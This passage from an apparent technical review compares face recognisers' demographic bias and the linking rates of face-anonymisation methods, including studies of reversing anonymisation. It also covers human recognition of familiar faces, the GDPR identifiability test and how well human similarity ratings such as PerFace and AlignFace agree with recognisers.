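The British test shows a similar trade-off with a single threshold. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated false positives in every group, but the software then found only 87% of Black people, compared with 98% of Asian people. A higher threshold for Black people alone would lower the 87% further. When a recogniser is worse for one group both at recognising the same person and at telling different people apart, no threshold can make both error rates equal to another group's.

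A working system would also have to decide which group a person belongs to. Some people have mixed ancestry, and false match rates change gradually from Ghana to Haiti to Kenya, with no natural boundary between groups. Applying a stricter test to someone because of apparent race would be hard to defend even if it equalised error rates.

Operators may resist stricter settings too. Grother recommends raising the threshold to control false positives and avoiding algorithms with large differences between groups. But Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to keep a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

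These objections are much weaker in a study of identity removal. The researchers already have group labels, so they can compare each edited face with strangers from the same group, and nobody is refused entry or investigated because of the result. Suppose unedited photographs score 0.68 with the reference pictures and an edited one scores 0.20. If all strangers average 0.01, the edit achieved 72% of the possible drop. If strangers in the person's own group average 0.12, it achieved 86%. But an attacker is likely to use one threshold for everyone, so a privacy claim should also include the match rate at a common threshold.

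### Balanced training data

If some faces get higher scores because the training data contains too few like them, adding more should lower those scores. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Their developers probably had many photographs of Chinese people to train on, but the algorithms also differ in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence that adding faces helps. The result does show that high false match rates for Chinese faces are not inevitable.

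Training a recogniser on a different collection of photographs does not guarantee that it will perform equally well across groups. The three recognisers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues were trained on three different collections, and all did best on White faces. Including equal numbers of people from each group may not be enough either if one group's photographs are blurrier, have more wrong labels or cover fewer poses. More training data also can't restore detail missing from a badly exposed photograph.

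Improvements also take years to reach the systems in use. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 of the software, from 2020, although version 5.9 was available. The manufacturer said updates had greatly reduced bias. The biased version was still in use when the government published the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) in December. Someone may run old recognisers as well as new ones on an anonymised photograph that is already online, so a privacy test that uses only the fairest current model could miss the risk from older models.

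### Reporting results by group

Reporting results separately for each group would have revealed the 30 failures in the example, and it does not require a new recogniser. Results should also be reported for combinations of characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity. In the British test, the figure for Black people was 5.5% overall, but 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. However, dividing a sample by sex, age and ethnicity can leave too few people in each group. NIST has enough government records to fill 50 groups, but a study with 200 faces would have only four in each.

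Group names don't always mean the same thing across studies. "Asian" in the British test means mainly Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi, whereas Liang and colleagues generated East Asian faces, so the two results can't be combined into one finding about Asian people. Skin colour alone is not a reliable substitute for group names. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* found that error rates did not rise steadily from light to dark skin. Heavy compression with JPEG 2000 widened the gap between skin tones by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, compared with at most 1.7 for the other formats, so the results also depend on how a study saves its pictures.

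Reducing the group results to one fairness number can also be misleading. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure reliable. Suppose one recogniser has false match rates of 0.001% and 0.1% in two groups, and another has 1% and 3%. The first has the larger ratio between groups (100 compared with 3), while the second has the larger difference (2 percentage points compared with about 0.1). People in the worse-off group would have far fewer false matches with the first recogniser, despite its larger ratio. If researchers publish the rates themselves, with the number of people and errors behind each, readers can see this whichever measure the researchers prefer.

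## Anonymised photographs and people who know the face

Anonymisation software replaces or distorts the face in a photograph and usually leaves the rest of the picture alone. Researchers test it by measuring the linking rate, which is the share of altered faces that score at or above a recogniser's threshold when compared with a real photograph of the same person. This rate shows how well a method protects people from that recogniser, but someone in a published photograph may worry more that a colleague or relative will recognise them.

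### Recent linking rates

In *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025) tested their own method and three earlier ones (RiDDLE, G2Face and iFADIT) on LFW. They anonymised one photograph from each same-person pair and compared it with the other, which they left untouched. Each of three recognisers had its own threshold, set on unaltered photographs to allow at most one false match in 1,000.

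| Photographs | FaceNet | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 90.96% | 99.06% | 99.62% |
| RiDDLE | 0.31% | 0.63% | 0.38% |
| G2Face | 0.10% | 0.63% | 1.08% |
| iFADIT | 1.15% | 1.71% | 1.19% |
| Labarbarie and colleagues' method | 0.28% | 0.56% | 0.49% |

The lowest linking rate in the table, 0.10%, is about what chance would produce, since roughly 0.1% of strangers also match at this threshold. A lower rate would therefore not be a useful improvement. The percentages are all consistent with a total of 2,864 comparisons, in which case 0.10% is three faces and 1.71% is 49.

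Match rates around 0.5% may not indicate much remaining likeness, since strangers of the same sex and ancestry match more often than strangers in general.

### Why the rates differ

Part of the difference comes from the recognisers. FaceNet was trained on CASIA-WebFace, the smallest of the three training collections, and missed about one in eleven untouched photographs. A recogniser that misses so many clear likenesses will probably miss faint ones too. For G2Face, the rates correspond to 3 faces with FaceNet, 18 with ArcFace and 31 with AdaFace, which is too large a difference to be chance. For RiDDLE, they correspond to 9, 18 and 11, a difference that could easily be chance.

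Average scores can give a different impression from match rates. On CelebA-HQ, faces altered by iFADIT averaged 0.29 with FaceNet and 0.12 with ArcFace, but on LFW, FaceNet matched fewer iFADIT faces than ArcFace did. FaceNet's scores for altered faces are more spread out and its thresholds tend to be higher, so its 0.29 can be weaker evidence of a match than it looks.

The threshold can matter even more than the recogniser. *Facial Identity Anonymization via Intrinsic and Extrinsic Attention Distraction* (Kuang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on 5,000 CelebA-HQ photographs with several thresholds. The table shows the linking rates for six of the methods. FaceNet's thresholds here are distances, so 1.1 is looser than 0.9.

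| Method | ArcFace, score above 0.35 | ArcFace, score above 0.30 | FaceNet, distance below 0.9 | FaceNet, distance below 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIAGAN | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| DeepPrivacy | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 15.0% |
| LDFA | 2.1% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| FALCO | 2.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| RiDDLE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Kuang and colleagues' method | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

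DeepPrivacy's rate ranges from 0.2% to 15.0% on the same pictures. The methods' ranking also changes, since FALCO does worse than LDFA with ArcFace but much better with FaceNet.

Some studies run a search instead of applying a threshold. In *Face Anonymization Made Simple*, Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2024) counted an altered face as linked if FaceNet ranked the original as the closest picture in the test set. The share of faces linked ranged from 0.5% to 9.8% across four methods. Many of the people their own method failed on were infants or Asian, groups that were rare in its training data.

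The result also depends on how much of the face the software replaces. *NullFace* (2025) describes a method that can leave chosen parts of the face visible. In a test on 1,000 people from CelebA-HQ, AdaFace re-identified 0.5% of them when the original features were hidden and 30.6% when the eyes and nose stayed visible. Leaving only the eyes visible made little difference. Leaving only the nose visible led to more re-identifications than leaving both the eyes and mouth visible, which suggests that the traditional black bar across the eyes may offer little protection.

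#### Conflicting results for the same method

Researchers often report better results for their own method than others later find. The paper that introduced *iFADIT* (2025) reports that the method hid identity better than every method it was compared with on both CelebA-HQ and LFW. Labarbarie and colleagues ranked it last on both datasets, though they too were comparing it with their own method.

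The results for G2Face conflict much more. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, Wei and colleagues found that about 99% of its faces still matched their originals, while Labarbarie and colleagues found 0.10 to 1.08%. The choice of comparison photograph can't explain the gap. Comparing an altered face with the photograph it came from should make a match easier, but both groups did this, Labarbarie and colleagues in their CelebA-HQ test. In that test, G2Face's average similarity score was only 0.04 with ArcFace, whereas Wei and colleagues' figures convert to an average of 0.58 over three recognisers. The two groups may have run the software with different settings, but the cause is unknown, and neither figure should be treated as settled.

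Wei and colleagues tested 12 methods on about 100,000 images. Only three gave useful protection, preventing 93 to 96% of matches. The other nine prevented at most 27%, and two of those prevented none.

### Restored photographs

Some anonymisers are reversible by design so that, for example, investigators can recover a face later. Labarbarie and colleagues' method turns the photograph into an array of random-looking numbers. A secret 128-bit key determines which numbers in the face region change sign, and an image generator produces a new face from the result. Anyone with the key can flip those signs back and recover something close to the original.

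When faces were restored with the correct key, FaceNet linked 38.8% of them to the right person, ArcFace 70.5% and AdaFace 70.2%. A key with a single wrong bit gave a different face. G2Face instead hides a copy of the original face inside the altered picture and needs no secret key to recover it. The same three models linked 24.8%, 76.3% and 79.9% of its restored faces to the right person, respectively. The low linking rates for G2Face's altered pictures are therefore little evidence of protection from somebody who has the software.

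Attackers can also reverse methods that were meant to be permanent. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) assumed in *Fantômas* that an attacker can run the anonymiser on other people's photographs. The attacker can then use the pairs of clear and anonymised pictures to train a network to turn anonymised pictures back into clear ones. The network restores pictures of the people under attack, and an ordinary recogniser compares the results with clear photographs.

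Of the 15 anonymisation methods tested, 11 were at least partly reversible. Blurring and pixelation average details together, but enough information remains for a network trained on faces to restore much of the lost detail. Cutting a picture into blocks and shuffling them removes none of the picture, and recognisers were almost as accurate on the restored pictures as on the originals. The most resistant methods replaced the face with a generated one or blended it with other people's faces, and recognition accuracy after restoration never exceeded 15% for these methods.

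One method replaces half the pixels with grey and meets a formal privacy guarantee, but the network reversed it almost perfectly. The guarantee only concerns images that differ in a single pixel, so it protects the colour of individual pixels without hiding who the person is.

The attacker doesn't need photographs of the people under attack to train the network. For most anonymisations, a network trained on artificial faces also worked on real ones. It did need examples from the anonymiser used on the target photographs, and training on a different one gave much worse results. *ReFaceX*, a more recent paper on reversible anonymisation, criticises many methods for not specifying what an attacker knows and can do. A linking rate measured only on the altered pictures doesn't account for an attacker who tries to undo the alteration.

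### Two early studies with human judges

Todt and colleagues also compared recognisers with people, in an online study in October 2022. They showed 98 participants pairs of photographs, one clear and one anonymised, and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The study tested 11 anonymisations with eight pairs each. Half the pairs showed the same person, and every pair received at least 34 answers.

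Three recognisers were tested on the same pairs, but with the restored picture in place of the anonymised one. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of same-person pairs they found with the share of their matches that were correct, were generally higher than the participants'. Most of the differences were below 0.15, but the recognisers did far better on block shuffling. The participants did better on two methods, DeepPrivacy and one that redraws the picture from a sample of its pixels, though scores on both methods were low.

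The study shows that restoring a picture and running a recogniser is a stronger attack than asking strangers to look at the anonymised version. It doesn't show that recognisers identify faces better than people do from the same picture, because the participants never saw the restored ones. Participants could also answer "not sure", which probably lowered their scores. The three recognisers each judged only four same-person pairs per anonymisation, making 12 decisions in total, so one decision changed the share they found by about eight percentage points, and many of the smaller differences could be chance.

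Kuang and colleagues published a smaller study in 2024, with around 30 participants. For each method, participants answered 20 questions that paired an anonymised face with another photograph of the original person, giving roughly 600 answers per method. In 40 further questions, they saw the top five results of a search for the anonymised face, in a photograph collection or on Google, and said whether that person appeared among them. These questions tested whether the new face could cause trouble for someone else who looks like it.

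Kuang and colleagues concluded that people and recognisers gave consistent results, but the two agreed less closely than that suggests. The researchers' own method did well with both. However, participants found CIAGAN's faces the hardest to recognise, while ArcFace linked 1.7% of them at its looser threshold and none of RiDDLE's. The researchers attributed CIAGAN's success with people to its distorted pictures. Distorted faces can evidently be harder for people to recognise than realistic replacements, even when a recogniser links more of them to the originals.

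In 2024, Todt and colleagues surveyed 450 people, but asked whether the pictures looked natural and appealing, not whom they showed. Wei and colleagues collected same-person judgements for their 2026 comparison. People and face recognisers ranked methods of the same type similarly, but their rankings disagreed when different types were compared. Like the participants in SUGAR's human study, the people in these experiments were mostly comparing faces they did not know.

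### People who know the face

People who know a face can recognise it in pictures that strangers find almost useless. *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) used clips of 20 lecturers from a cheap security camera at the entrance to a university department. Three groups of 20 people each watched ten of the clips, then looked at good photographs of all 20 lecturers and rated how sure they were that each had appeared.

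Students taught by all the lecturers were very accurate. Students from other departments could barely separate the lecturers they had seen from those they hadn't. Police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service did no better than the students from other departments, so experience of identifying people evidently didn't make up for not knowing the lecturers.

People also struggle to match unfamiliar faces in good pictures. Burton and colleagues describe experiments in which participants saw a high-quality image of a stranger and looked for the same person among ten photographs taken on the same day. Participants made errors about 25% of the time, even with the same pose and no time limit.

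People who know a face can often still recognise it after it has been pixelated or blurred. Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity*, showed participants short television clips and stills of famous people with their faces masked in these ways. Participants still recognised many of them, and did better with moving clips than with stills. *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (Demanet, Dhont and colleagues, 2007) reports that participants in the pixelation experiment identified 55% of the famous people when the face was 10 pixels wide and 78% when it was 20 pixels wide.

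The pupils are a little less than half a face's width apart, so a face 10 pixels wide has four or five pixels between them. At about that resolution, ArcFace did worse than a coin toss in *Peepers & Pixels*. The television viewers had a different task and could also see hair and clothes, but a failed match on a pixelated face is no evidence that a fan or a friend would fail to recognise the person.

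*Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017) directly compared celebrities with people whom the participants knew personally and found masking equally effective for both. The strongest masking prevented participants from recognising voices but did not fully prevent them from recognising faces. The two groups might differ with other acquaintances, and the study doesn't rule out that close family recognise masked faces more easily.

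#### Why familiarity changes the task

Noyes (2016) points out in *Face Recognition in Challenging Situations* that people recognise familiar faces reliably and unfamiliar ones unreliably, and that several pictures of one person can appear to show different people. A stranger comparing two photographs has to decide whether a difference comes from the person or from the picture. A nose may look broader because of the lens or because it belongs to someone else. A friend has seen the face in many kinds of light, at different angles and perhaps over many years, and knows how much it varies.

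People who know a face also rely on different parts of it than people who don't. Demanet and colleagues cite experiments in which the eyes, nose and mouth were more useful than the hair and chin for recognising familiar people. For unfamiliar faces, the outer parts were at least as useful as the inner parts.

Strangers could underestimate or overestimate how well an anonymiser hides a person from friends. If the software replaces the inner face but keeps the hair, a stranger may think both pictures show the same person because the hair matches, while a friend notices at once that the eyes and mouth are wrong. If it changes the hair but leaves much of the inner face intact, a stranger may think the pictures show two different people, while a friend may still recognise the same person in both.

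Few anonymisation studies recruit people who know the subjects, but one experiment with brain scans did. In *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration*, participants saw a rotating head reconstructed from a scan and had to pick the matching person from ten photographs. One group of 50 people knew the faces to varying degrees, and a second group of 41 knew none of them. A study of anonymised photographs could recruit two such groups and report their results separately.

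### Hair, clothing and setting

A recogniser's crop leaves out most of what surrounds the face. Demanet and colleagues tested how much some of those surroundings help people identify someone whose face is pixelated. They took frontal portraits of 90 celebrities and 90 unknown people and pixelated the face alone, the face and hair, or the whole head and shoulders, with faces 8, 14 or 20 pixels wide. The analysis covered 36 participants, who saw each person once for three seconds and had to give a name or an equally specific description. It excluded celebrities whom a participant did not recognise in the unmasked picture.

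When faces were 20 pixels wide, visible hair and clothes made no clear difference to recognition. When faces were 8 pixels wide, pixelating the hair as well made recognition significantly harder, and pixelating the clothes and shoulders made it harder still. When the software masked only the face, participants identified at least 45% of the celebrities, however coarse the pixels. Over the whole experiment, they wrongly gave a name to an unknown person about 8% of the time, so lucky guesses explain few of these identifications.

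Clothes, build and gait seem to help mainly in combination with some information from the face. In a second experiment, Burton and colleagues covered the head or body of the people in the security footage, or replaced the footage with seven still frames to hide their gait. The 25 participants were students who knew ten of the 15 people. Covering the body or hiding the gait lowered recognition only slightly. With the head covered, participants recognised very few people on first viewing, although they could still see the other cues.

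The black box over the head also hid the hair, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that hair helps. It suggests that a lecturer's build and clothes are rarely enough to identify them. Close friends might do better, especially if the person photographed has a distinctive coat or tattoo.

Neither experiment tested the effect of the setting. Demanet and colleagues used plain white backgrounds, and every clip from the security camera showed the same door. In a real photograph, the setting can greatly reduce the number of people it might show. Suppose a picture shows the kitchen of a firm with 40 employees, and the hair and build fit one person in 20. A colleague has about two candidates left before looking at the face. A recogniser that searches a million faces can't use the kitchen to narrow its search, because the kitchen is outside the crop.

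Developers of anonymisers often count unchanged surroundings as an advantage. Kung and colleagues designed their method to keep the background, expression and gaze direction, and Labarbarie and colleagues list hair and background among the "identity-irrelevant" features that theirs preserves. But somebody who knows the person's haircut and living room can use those features to recognise them, even though they may be irrelevant to ArcFace. A test with familiar observers should therefore use the complete photograph. If it also includes the cropped face, the difference between the two results shows how much the surroundings help observers recognise the person.

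### When people and recognisers disagree

Some privacy tools, like TIP-IM, are designed to fool face-recognition software but not people, so that friends can still enjoy a photograph on social media. Calling the result anonymous is misleading, since anyone who knows the person can name them. The protection may not last against software either, since Todt and colleagues found that their network could largely undo the changes made by one well-known tool of this kind.

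Such tools also explain why Wei and colleagues found that people and recognisers ranked methods of different types differently. A method that changes a face slightly can get the same score as one that replaces it entirely, even though people can still recognise the person after the slight change and may not after the replacement. A table that ranks both methods by score therefore shows only how well they work against recognisers.

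A recogniser can also link faces that people cannot. Kuang and colleagues describe two earlier methods designed to change a face enough to mislead human viewers while keeping the identity that a recogniser measures. If a newspaper used such a method to hide a witness, readers might see a stranger, but anyone with a recogniser could find the witness's name. Shuffled blocks are a simpler case. A person sees only a jumble, but a recogniser can identify the face once software has put the blocks back in order.

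### The European test of identifiability

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a photograph is anonymous only if the person in it is not or no longer identifiable. According to Recital 26, this depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the organisation that holds the photograph or by somebody else. Relevant factors include the cost, the time needed and the technology available.

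The test includes no recogniser score or permitted linking rate. A free recogniser with a collection of named photographs, or software that restores the face, may be a likely means of identification. A colleague who will probably see the picture and recognise the person can also matter. The likelihood of each depends on where the photograph appears and who has a reason to identify the person, so the same altered picture might be anonymous in one setting but not in another.

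An organisation that uses a reversible method and keeps the secret key can restore the face, so the altered photograph remains personal data for that organisation, however low the linking rate is. Under the recital, organisations should also consider technological developments, so a test with one current recogniser is weak support for publishing a photograph that will stay online for years.

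## Human ratings of facial similarity

Face recognisers are not trained on how alike two different people look, but the distances between face embeddings may still agree with human judgements of resemblance. Psychologists have tested this by asking volunteers to compare pairs of faces and checking the answers against the distances that various networks compute. Two other groups have trained networks on people's answers, so that the score reflects perceived resemblance instead of identity labels.

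### Distances in a 3D face model

In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) asked 26 people to judge how different pairs of artificial faces looked. The faces came from the Basel Face Model, a statistical model of how faces vary, based on 3D scans of 200 adults. The model describes each face's shape and colouring with a set of values, which measure how many standard deviations the face lies from the average. The distance between two faces is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values.

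The participants saw 232 pairs of faces, all from the front and in the same light. On a large touchscreen, they arranged eight pairs at a time, from identical at the bottom to most different at the top. They then placed a line so that the pairs below it were those that seemed to show the same person. Each pair therefore received both a similarity rating and an identity judgement.

On average, ratings correlated at 0.80 between two participants and at 0.85 between two sessions with the same participant. Distance in the face model predicted the ratings about as well, with a fit of 0.82 for a straight line and 0.86 for an S-shaped curve. It also predicted quite well which pairs of faces participants would judge to be the same person.

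No model can match every participant exactly, because participants disagree with one another. The highest correlation a model could achieve is called the noise ceiling. Suppose each participant's ratings consist of a shared judgement plus independent noise. If two participants' ratings correlate at 0.80, a model that matched the shared judgement exactly would correlate with each of them at √0.80, or about 0.89. By this rough calculation, a fit of 0.86 is close to the ceiling.

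The S-shaped curve is flat at both ends, so participants hardly distinguished degrees of difference among very similar pairs or among very different ones. The identity line lay close to the point where the upper end flattens, so once two faces looked like different people, a further increase in distance made little difference to the rating. People may therefore barely notice the differences between removal methods that all score near zero.

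Jozwik and colleagues compared 16 measures. VGG-Face, the older recogniser from the lookalike study, predicted the ratings best. The face model's own distance was competitive with the best networks. A network trained to name objects also did well, as did GIST, a simple summary of the edges in a picture at different scales and angles. The measures' predictions correlated with one another at 0.81 on average, which made it hard to tell which measure came closest to human perception.

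### Six networks with different training

Frontal faces in constant light may have made the task too easy. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) used more varied faces and trained six networks with the same 16-layer design that differed only in their training task and training images.

The experiment divided 864 participants into groups of 12, and each group judged one of 72 sets of face pairs. Participants ranked six pairs at a time by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Some sets showed frontal faces from the Basel model, and others showed two Basel heads turned 45 degrees apart. The rest used photorealistic faces from StyleGAN3, an image generator. Half of the sets contained random pairs, and the other half contained pairs designed to make the six networks disagree as much as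 possible.

For each group of six pairs, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a network's order and a participant's. The table gives the gap between each network and the noise ceiling, so smaller numbers are better. The first three columns cover random pairs, and the last combines all the sets.

| What the network learned | Frontal | Turned heads | Photorealistic | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
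| Identifying people, from photographs | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Identifying people, from Basel faces | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Recovering 3D shape, pose and lighting, from Basel faces | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Naming objects, from photographs | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing faces, from photographs | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Reconstructing faces, from Basel faces | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

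The gaps use Fisher's z, which rescales a correlation ρ as

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If the ceiling were a correlation of 0.70, a network with a gap of 0.15 would have a correlation of 0.62, and one with a gap of 0.60 would have a correlation of 0.26. These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers give very heavy weight to groups ranked in exactly the same order. Each of these counts as about 7.3 on the scale used for the gaps, while a correlation of 0.9 counts as 1.5. The gaps are therefore better for comparing networks than for judging how far each one falls below the ceiling.

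The networks did not differ significantly on random frontal faces, much as in the earlier experiment. With more varied faces, the network trained to identify people from photographs had the smallest gap on photorealistic faces and the largest on turned heads. This fits the evidence that changing pose lowers identity scores even for the same person.

Across all the sets, the network that identified people from photographs tied for first place with the one that recovered 3D shape and the one that named objects. Training a network to tell people apart can therefore produce distances that partly agree with human judgements, but training it only to name objects can work equally well. None of the six networks came close to the noise ceiling across all the sets.

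These results may overstate how closely recognisers agree with people in normal use. Both studies compared people's judgements with the layer of each network that agreed best with them. In the first study, agreement peaked before the final layers and then declined. An identity score uses the final embedding, even if an earlier layer agrees better with people. Also, Guo and colleagues trained their identity networks with ordinary classification without a margin, so the experiment doesn't directly test ArcFace or CurricularFace.

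### PerFace and the choice of a replacement face

When an anonymiser swaps in another person's face, the new face shouldn't look too much like the original, but it can look unnatural if it differs in age or sex. In *PerFace*, Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues (2025) therefore wanted a score that could distinguish a close lookalike from someone who looks completely different.

The researchers chose 80 images from CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 80 groups of three other people. They swapped the three faces in a group onto the same image, so all three results had the same hair and skin tone. Annotators then chose which of two swapped faces looked more like the third. The dataset has 6,400 of these triplets, with three answers for each from a pool of 18 annotators.

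PerFace is an ArcFace network with further training on these answers. If x is the embedding of the reference face, x⁺ that of the face most annotators chose and x⁻ that of the other face, the loss is

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(x,x^-)-\cos(x,x^+)+0.1\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the chosen face scores at least 0.1 higher than the other one. In one of the paper's examples, ArcFace gave 0.288 to the chosen face and 0.314 to the other, so it ranked them in the wrong order and its loss was 0.126. PerFace gave 0.183 and 0.055, so its loss was zero. PerFace's scores can both be lower than ArcFace's because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

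The test counted a network as correct if it gave the higher score to the face that the annotators chose. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Network | Correct |
|---|---|
| PerFace | 91.7% |
| VGG-Face | 75.0% |
| FaceNet | 71.5% |
| ArcFace | 70.1% |
| OpenFace | 66.0% |

The test included only triplets on which all three annotators agreed. These are probably the easiest comparisons for people, so ArcFace's 70.1% looks rather poor. PerFace's 91.7% does not measure how well it handles comparisons on which people disagree.

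PerFace is also more accurate on faces it was trained on. When the swapped-in faces had appeared in its training, it was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 60.0% for ArcFace without the extra training. When neither those faces nor the photographs they were swapped into had appeared, the figures were 86.2% and 69.0%. An organisation with a fixed set of replacement faces could train on them and get the larger gain, but for new faces a gain of about 17 percentage points is the better estimate.

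The annotators compared swapped faces only with other swapped faces, never with the person in the original photograph. Kumagai and colleagues then used PerFace to sort possible replacements by how similar they looked to the person they wanted to hide. They showed examples of the sorted faces but did not test whether people could still recognise the original person after the swap.

### AlignFace and 480 sets of edited faces

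In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) asked 78 raters which of two edited versions of a face looked more similar to the original photograph. They used photographs of 120 people, 80 of them White and 40 Asian, to form 480 triplets, each containing an original and two edits. Each edit changed between 3 and 15 of 20 attributes, such as lip thickness, skin colour or the distance between the pupils. The researchers report 8,880 usable ratings, about 18 per triplet.

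AlignFace, the measure trained on these ratings, first estimates how much two faces differ in each attribute. It does this with a network that links face pictures to text, using prompts such as "eyebrow shape". Another 611 raters had compared the same edits one attribute at a time, and their answers trained this step. The second step combines the 20 differences into one overall difference:

$$d=\sigma\Bigl(\beta+\sum_{i=1}^{20}f_i(c_i)\Bigr)$$

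Here cᵢ is the estimated difference in attribute i, and fᵢ is a learned curve that never falls as the difference grows. β is a constant, and the function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. With these curves, a change in face width, for example, can have little effect until it becomes large. For each triplet, the software calculates d for both edits and picks the edit with the smaller value.

AlignFace agreed with the raters on 87% of the test triplets. The other percentages here are approximate, calculated from the gaps below 87% that the paper reports.

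| Measure | What it compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AlignFace | 20 facial attributes | 87% |
| DreamSim | pictures in general, trained on human ratings | 80% |
| CLIP | pictures in general, trained with text | 79% |
| ArcFace | identity | 75% |
| LPIPS | pictures in general, trained on human ratings | 75% |
| CosFace | identity | 72% |
| FaceNet | identity | 70% |
| PSNR | individual pixels | 68% |

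The three recognisers did significantly worse than AlignFace, but DreamSim and CLIP did not. ArcFace did no better than LPIPS, which is not designed for faces, and only seven points better than comparing pixels. The version of ArcFace tested here used a different type of network from the usual one, so a standard release might score somewhat higher or lower.

The test set seems to have been very small. The paper gives the gaps to six decimal places, and they are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 61 for AlignFace and 57 out of 76 for ArcFace. With 76 triplets, ArcFace's true agreement could plausibly be between 65 and 85%. If each triplet counted once, a gap this large between AlignFace and ArcFace would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The reported p-value is 0.001, so the significance test probably used more than one result per triplet.

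Huang, Zhang and Lim also excluded triplets on which 30 to 70% of raters chose the same edit. With 18 raters, a triplet split 12 to 6 would be excluded, while one split 13 to 5 would stay. This is a sensible way to get reliable training labels, but it removes close comparisons from the test. Two good removal methods may well produce pictures about equally similar to the original, and the 87% doesn't apply to such pairs.

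The raters also disagreed with one another at times. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.604, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally popular options, that means two raters made the same choice about 80% of the time. If all triplets were equally hard, a typical rater would side with the majority in about 89% of them. AlignFace may therefore predict the majority's choice nearly as well as another rater would.

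#### Why recognisers disagree with the raters

ArcFace's agreement with people is similar across quite different tests. It was about 70% on PerFace's swapped faces, 75% on AlignFace's edited faces and 67% on F-Bench's generated portraits. PerFace and AlignFace left out the comparisons on which people disagreed most, so ArcFace's agreement would probably have been lower on their full sets.

Some of this disagreement arises because a recogniser is trained to identify people, so it gives little weight to haircuts, make-up and lighting. Raters judging which of two edits looks more similar have no reason to ignore a haircut. ArcFace's scores can therefore differ from the raters' similarity judgements even when it correctly identifies both edits as the same person.

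### Looking similar and being the same person

An edited picture can look less like the original photograph and still be easier to recognise. Suppose one edit gives a dark-haired woman short blonde hair but leaves her eyes, nose and mouth unchanged, while another keeps her hair and replaces those features. Many raters may choose the second picture as more similar to the original, but her sister would probably recognise her only in the first. A measure trained on the raters' answers would then give the second picture a worse privacy score, even though it hides her identity better.

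Similarity can also be high between different people, such as the identical twins in the pose study. A rater could correctly say both that the twins look very much alike and that they are two people.

Choosing between two pictures ranks them but doesn't show how recognisable either one is. Suppose friends can recognise the person in 95% of one tool's stronger likenesses and 90% of its weaker ones, but in only 4% and 2% of another tool's. Raters could make the same choice in every triplet for both tools, even though the first tool protects almost nobody and the second protects almost everyone. The agreement figures for PerFace and AlignFace would not reveal this difference, because the raters never said whether a face still showed the original person.

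Participants in the touchscreen experiment judged identity by drawing one line across their arrangement of face pairs, which tied these judgements to similarity. They could not say that a very different pair showed one person while a more similar pair showed two. Jozwik and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest experiments that would allow such answers.

Even so, the participants surprisingly often accepted moderately different faces as the same person. They may have been allowing for age, a tan or a change in weight. An anonymiser may therefore make a face look noticeably different without changing it enough for strangers to see someone else.

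*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) introduced SemSim, a measure trained on a more relevant kind of label, which records whether people found a reconstructed image recognisable. SemSim learns to place an original image close to its recognisable reconstructions and far from the unrecognisable ones. Researchers could train a similar measure on anonymised faces, although the labels would still depend on whether the annotators knew the people shown.

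### Raters from different ethnic groups

People differ in which features they use to judge similarity. Huang, Zhang and Lim analysed the choices of White and Asian raters separately for faces from the raters' own group and faces from the other group. The table gives several attributes' shares of the total weight in each analysis.

| Attribute | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Hair length | 20% | 7% |
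| Height of face relative to width | 16% | 10% |
| Forehead height | 11% | 8% |
| Eye size | 10% | 3% |
| Eye shape | 4% | 8% |
| Nose shape | 2% | 6% |
| Skin texture | 2% | 8% |
| Skin colour | 2% | 7% |

The first three attributes together account for 47% of the weight in the own-group analysis and 25% in the other-group one. For skin colour and texture, the shares are 3% and 15%. Each analysis explains only about half of the variation in raters' choices, so the shares describe general tendencies and would not reliably predict one person's answer.

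Some of the difference between own-group and other-group ratings could also come from White and Asian raters judging all faces differently. The study had 35 White and 35 Asian raters, but twice as many White faces as Asian ones. If the ratings were spread evenly, White raters gave two-thirds of the own-group ratings and Asian raters gave two-thirds of the other-group ratings. Separate results for each group of raters on each group of faces would show how much of the difference this explains.

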